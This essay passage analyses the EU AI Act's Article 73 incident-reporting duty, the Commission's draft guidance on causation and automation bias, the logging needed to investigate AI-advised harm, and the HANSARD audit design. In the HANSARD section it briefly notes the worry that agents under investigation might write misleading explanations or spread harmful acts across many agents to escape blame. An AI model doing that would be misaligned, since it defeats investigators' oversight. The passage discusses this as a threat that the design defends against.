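Advice causes harm only through someone's decision, so without the word "indirectly" the AI Act's definition would exclude most of this harm. But the Act requires a report only if harm has occurred. It would not require one if a colleague had noticed the woman's cancelled scan and reordered it. European device law, however, also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm.

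The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for "widespread" infringements, which affect people in several EU countries. A provider can send an incomplete report first, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

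The deadlines are somewhat circular because they run from awareness of a serious incident, but an event is only a serious incident if the AI led to the harm. A provider that doubts this link could argue that it was never aware of a serious incident. That argument is weaker for deaths, where the threshold is lower.

### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). Later in November, it listed the guidance as still in preparation. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still referred to a draft in August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

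The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a version of the but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is causal if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. If the woman also had a torn aorta that would have killed her the same evening, the label would still have caused the death she actually suffered. Like the ordinary but-for test, this version doesn't handle overdetermination.

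The test also requires an investigator to imagine the event without the incident, which here is the wrong label. Removing the error presumably leaves a correct label rather than no label. On the earlier figures, comparing against a correct label instead of no label raises the probability from 37% to 75%.

The draft is less clear about how sure the provider must be of causation. It adds in brackets that the harm may be "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred. The first phrase resembles Article 73, but the second sounds like the standard of proof in a civil court. If providers waited until causation was more likely than not, the system would give little early warning, which is the first purpose the draft lists. The Act's wording also favours the lower threshold, "reasonably likely".

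The draft gives four examples of indirect causation:

- An incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis or treatment, which harms the patient.
- An AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A credit score wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
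- A recruitment system discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who pass.

The second example is nearly identical to the woman's case. In all four, a harm can result from a human decision and still count as the AI's effect, which is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's withdrawn 2022 liability proposal. In the hiring example, the employer never sees the rejected applicants, so nobody has to determine how much a person relied on each output.

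However, harm caused indirectly isn't always reportable. Under the draft, providers would report a breach of rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a credit score excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A data error that loses one applicant a loan would probably not be reportable. A large-scale pattern is also easier to prove, because rejection rates can reveal it even if nobody knows why a particular person was refused.

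The draft is also unclear about whether providers must report ordinary errors. It lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, but describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Even a good tool mislabels some patients, and its maker knows this in advance. If every misclassification counts, the provider would have to report every false "low risk" result that led to a death. If only unplanned deviations count, it would report only errors beyond the tool's stated performance. The EU's guidance on laboratory tests has manufacturers report expected errors as trends, but the AI draft has no such rule.

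### Is automation bias an "unexpected" error?

The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could argue that a doctor who cancels a justified scan because of a label has made an unexpected error. If authorities accepted this argument, the exclusion would cover many cases of automation bias, which are the cases where the advice influenced the decision most.

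Automation bias is better read as an expected error. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which it calls "automation bias". Experiments have measured this tendency repeatedly, so a provider can hardly claim it was unexpected. The Commission's low-risk example also involves a doctor who misses something that should have been easy to find.

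Some errors would fall outside the duty, such as a doctor reading the label of the patient in the next bed. But an authority might want to hear about those too, because five doctors making the same mistake would suggest a badly designed screen. European device law allows for this by counting use errors that result from a device's ergonomic features, as noted in a footnote in the draft.

The provider is also the first to decide whether a user's error was unexpected, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it was. The final guidance could prevent many disputes by stating that over-reliance is foreseeable.

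### Why most medical cases fall outside the duty

If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Deaths and injuries are reported under device law. The draft's medical examples therefore mostly describe cases that nobody would report under the AI Act. They still show what "indirectly" means, and they could apply to health software that is high-risk without being a device, perhaps including some systems for sorting emergency calls. The European Commission acknowledges this limit later in the draft, but it has left a placeholder where the example for devices should be.

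The split matters more because device law doesn't cover all the same events as the AI Act. A single false "low risk" result that counts as a misclassification under the AI Act may not be an incident under device law if the tool is as accurate as advertised. The woman's death could therefore meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and still go unreported under both laws. If the tool mislabelled young women more often than other patients, the provider might have to report that under the AI Act as a breach of equality law, but the report would be about discrimination rather than her death.

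Under the AI Act, financial firms that already have to report major IT incidents under sector rules, including many lenders, would report only breaches of rights.

The full reporting duty still applies to uses such as assessing offenders. Suppose a court in the EU releases someone whom a tool scored as low risk, and that person kills somebody. The score may have led indirectly to the death, so the 10-day reporting limit could apply. The Wisconsin bail figures suggested that cash bail would have prevented at most about one in five new crimes. If that held for killings, the provider would not have to report the death under the "more probable" test, but might have to under the "reasonable likelihood" test.

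Article 73 usually doesn't cover general chatbots because their makers don't intend them for any of the high-risk uses. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which the draft doesn't cover. Under a 2026 amendment, makers of such models who also sell high-risk systems built on them will generally send their incident reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

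### Whether Article 73 applies yet

That amendment is part of the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law that simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026), the European Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The main rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

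Sources disagree about whether the regulation delayed Article 73, which covers incident reporting. The regulation delays only the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the regulation didn't delay apply from 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists incident reporting as in force from that date. Latvijas Banka instead gives the later dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

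In practice, Latvijas Banka is probably right. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the delayed part. The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. An emergency tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

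Even if Article 73 already applies, the duties needed to make it work do not. The delayed part contains the duties to keep logs and the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, which the draft guidance would require within 24 hours. Providers would therefore have to report incidents before hospitals are required to tell them about those incidents or anyone is required to keep the relevant records.

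### What US incident reports show

The US has collected reports on medical devices for decades. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of reports on devices that use machine learning, covered 266 events reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% involved reported harm to a patient. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events.

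Only 7% of events involved problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. There were fewer than 20 of these events, and staff may report a misused device mainly when someone gets hurt, so the ratio could overstate the danger. Still, it suggests that regulators who look only for faulty software will miss some of the most serious cases.

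Even a useful report may explain only why an output was wrong, as in the HeartFlow case that Babic and colleagues describe. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found that reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from the user's.

Harm from AI advice is especially likely to go unreported. If a doctor trusts a false "low risk" label, nothing seems wrong at the time. When the patient returns with a clot, hospital staff see a missed diagnosis, and the chart may not mention the label. People have less reason to suspect the tool the more completely the doctor relied on it. Most reports come from manufacturers, who know a lot about the device but little about the doctor's reasoning.

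The database also doesn't record how often each tool is used. Ten reports about one tool and two about another may only mean that more hospitals use the first, or that its users are more careful about reporting. Some advisory software falls outside the reporting system because, since 2016, US law has not treated certain software as a medical device if it makes recommendations to clinicians and lets them independently review the basis for each one.

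### The records that settle each link

An investigator could do much better with eight records from the time of the decision. The last column covers the AI Act's general logging rule for high-risk systems.

| Record | What it helps to settle | Does the logging rule clearly require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings, including cut-offs and hidden instructions | why the output was wrong, and whether others got the same error | no, though technical documentation must describe versions |
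| Exact input | whether the error came from the data or the model | only for some biometric systems |
| Output as displayed, including wording, colour and position | what the person was told | no |
| Time the person opened it | whether the advice came before the decision | no |
| Pre-advice judgement | whether the advice changed the decision | no |
| Whether the person overrode the advice, and why | how they weighed it | no |
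| Other information available at the time | whether something else explains the decision | no |
| Outcome, with dates | whether a different decision would have prevented the harm | no, though providers must monitor performance after sale |

A single record can rule out the label as a cause. For example, a log might show that the doctor cancelled the scan before opening the label.

Showing that the label caused the death usually requires combining several records. The scan order shows what the doctor intended, the display log shows that the label appeared afterward, and the absence of new test results rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

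The record must show the output as the doctor saw it. A database might hold "0.04" when the doctor saw and responded to a green banner reading "low risk". For a chatbot, the record must include the whole conversation and anything the system had retained from earlier ones.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but the Act specifies what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked it. When AI advises doctors, lenders or employers, the Act has no equally specific requirement to record the person's part in the decision.

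Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what AI systems do, calls this short compared with the time litigation takes. Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI over his embolism, filed his claim about a year after it happened. His messages survived, but a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them by then.

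For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That could help a rejected applicant, but the explanation comes from the employer or lender, which may not have recorded how much it relied on the AI's score.

### Running the model again

If the hospital has kept the input and the model version, investigators can rerun that version on the same input and check whether the output is the same. If the model now outputs "high risk" instead of "low risk", the fault may lie in the display or in data that changed on the way to the model. If it outputs "low risk" again, they can change one item of the input at a time. For example, the record may have given the woman's heart rate as 70 when it was 130. If correcting that entry changes the label to "high risk", the error came from the data.

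Once a provider has reported an incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires it to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance applies this to any change that could hinder the assessment, including software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. The provider can still fix a dangerous fault once it has told the authorities. But the rule gives little protection against a routine update that replaces the model before anyone notices the harm, and it doesn't expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the old version.

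Chatbots are harder to replay because they generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Recording the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) helps, although small numerical differences between machines can still change the answer. Without an exact replay, investigators have to repeat the question many times.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rash in 12 of 100 replays of a conversation. The true rate is then probably between 7% and 20%. Even if none of the 100 answers is dangerous, the rate could be as high as about 3%, so a developer can't show that the user invented the conversation by getting a few safe answers. Whatever the rate, the original message, if it survives, is the evidence of what the chatbot told that user. The replays help show whether other users are at risk.

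A long conversation is even harder to replay. If the chatbot gives a different second answer, the user's stored third message no longer follows from it. Investigators can keep the earlier messages unchanged and replay one answer at a time, but to test a different conversation from start to finish, they have to guess how the user would have responded.

None of this works if the developer no longer makes the model available, as with the version of ChatGPT that Bowen Wan used.

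### The HANSARD design

Sardianos and colleagues published HANSARD in August 2026 for systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. They worry that the agents under investigation produce the record, and that these agents might write misleading explanations or spread a harmful act across so many agents that none is a but-for cause.

In their design, independent recorders capture every call to a model, use of a tool, message between agents, change to stored memory and delegation of a task. The recorders number their entries, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. They also store the model version, the random seed and the replies from outside tools, which lets investigators replay an event without carrying out its real-world actions again. To test whether one agent's action mattered, they remove it and compare:

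effect = P(harm in replay) − P(harm in replay without the action)

If the other agents would have filled the gap, the effect is close to zero. Investigators then hold some of those agents to what they actually did, as in Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation, and run the test again. The design also compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

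ρ = (effect of all − sum of separate effects) / effect of all

Suppose either of two agents would have caused the same harm alone. The harm still occurs if either one is removed, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, meaning the group caused the harm even though neither agent was decisive. If the harm needed both agents, removing either prevents it, and ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

Sardianos and colleagues would also limit what an investigator can claim on each kind of evidence.

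| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | a plausible story based on correlations in the record | ideas to investigate |
| E1 | a sealed record from one recorder, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | a description of what was recorded |
| E2 | the same, plus replays showing that the action made a difference | a claim of causation |
| E3 | the same, confirmed by independent recorders in separate organisations | a claim that names a responsible party |

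The paper proposes an architecture but doesn't describe a working system or report any tests. Nobody has checked what values of ρ should cause concern, whether companies could afford the recording, or when a replay is a valid guide to what would have happened. For closed models that change without notice, the paper acknowledges that the effect may be impossible to estimate and says investigators should then make no causal claim.

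HANSARD also doesn't solve the main problem with advice, because a replay can't reproduce the doctor's decision. Replaying the software without the label shows what the software would have done next, but not whether the doctor would have kept the scan. The design could establish what the screen showed at 2.01 pm. To claim that the label caused the doctor's decision, an investigator would still need the doctor's earlier scan order or a comparison of decisions made with and without the label.

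One of its ideas would transfer easily. Before a system goes into use, its operator publishes a signed statement of what it will record and how long it will keep the records. If a log is missing later, a court or regulator can tell whether the hospital lost it or never promised to keep it, which affects what a court may infer from its absence.

### Privacy, workload and defensive records

The eight records would hold much sensitive information. A chatbot's logs may include things users have told nobody else, and a hospital's logs would contain patients' medical details and a minute-by-minute account of what its doctors looked at. European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but investigators would prefer to keep everything for years.

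Sardianos and colleagues suggest a partial compromise in which an organisation keeps a short digital fingerprint of each record for years and the record itself for less time. If a copy turns up later, perhaps on a patient's phone, the fingerprint can prove it is genuine. But nobody can reconstruct a deleted record from its fingerprint, so organisations would still need to keep the records themselves longer in serious cases. A hospital could keep full records for every patient who dies or returns within a month, and delete the rest on the normal schedule.

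Software can collect most of the records without taking up anyone's time, but doctors need time to note their judgement before they see the AI's advice. If an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and each note takes 15 seconds, the notes take 50 minutes a day. Asking for them in a fifth of cases would cut that to 10 minutes. Angioni and Di Bello propose prompting doctors in risky cases and in a random sample of the others, which is a sensible way to choose the cases.

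Asking for a reason only when doctors override the tool could make tired doctors even more likely to agree with it, because disagreeing would take a sentence instead of one click. Some doctors would also pick the first reason on the menu. A hospital could avoid the imbalance by also asking for a reason after a random sample of agreements.

Doctors may also write their notes with a future lawsuit in mind. A note such as "AI output considered, independent judgement applied" would protect the doctor, but an investigator would learn nothing from it, particularly if it appeared in every chart. Doctors have less control over automatic timestamps, which can contradict a note written later. But if managers use the timestamps to find doctors who often disagree with the tool, doctors will learn to disagree with it less often.

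Legal protection can make people more candid. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send safety analyses to specialist organisations in confidence, and courts generally can't obtain them. The law doesn't protect the original medical record, so a doctor who honestly writes "planning a scan" there before seeing the tool's label may be creating the strongest evidence against both the tool and themselves.
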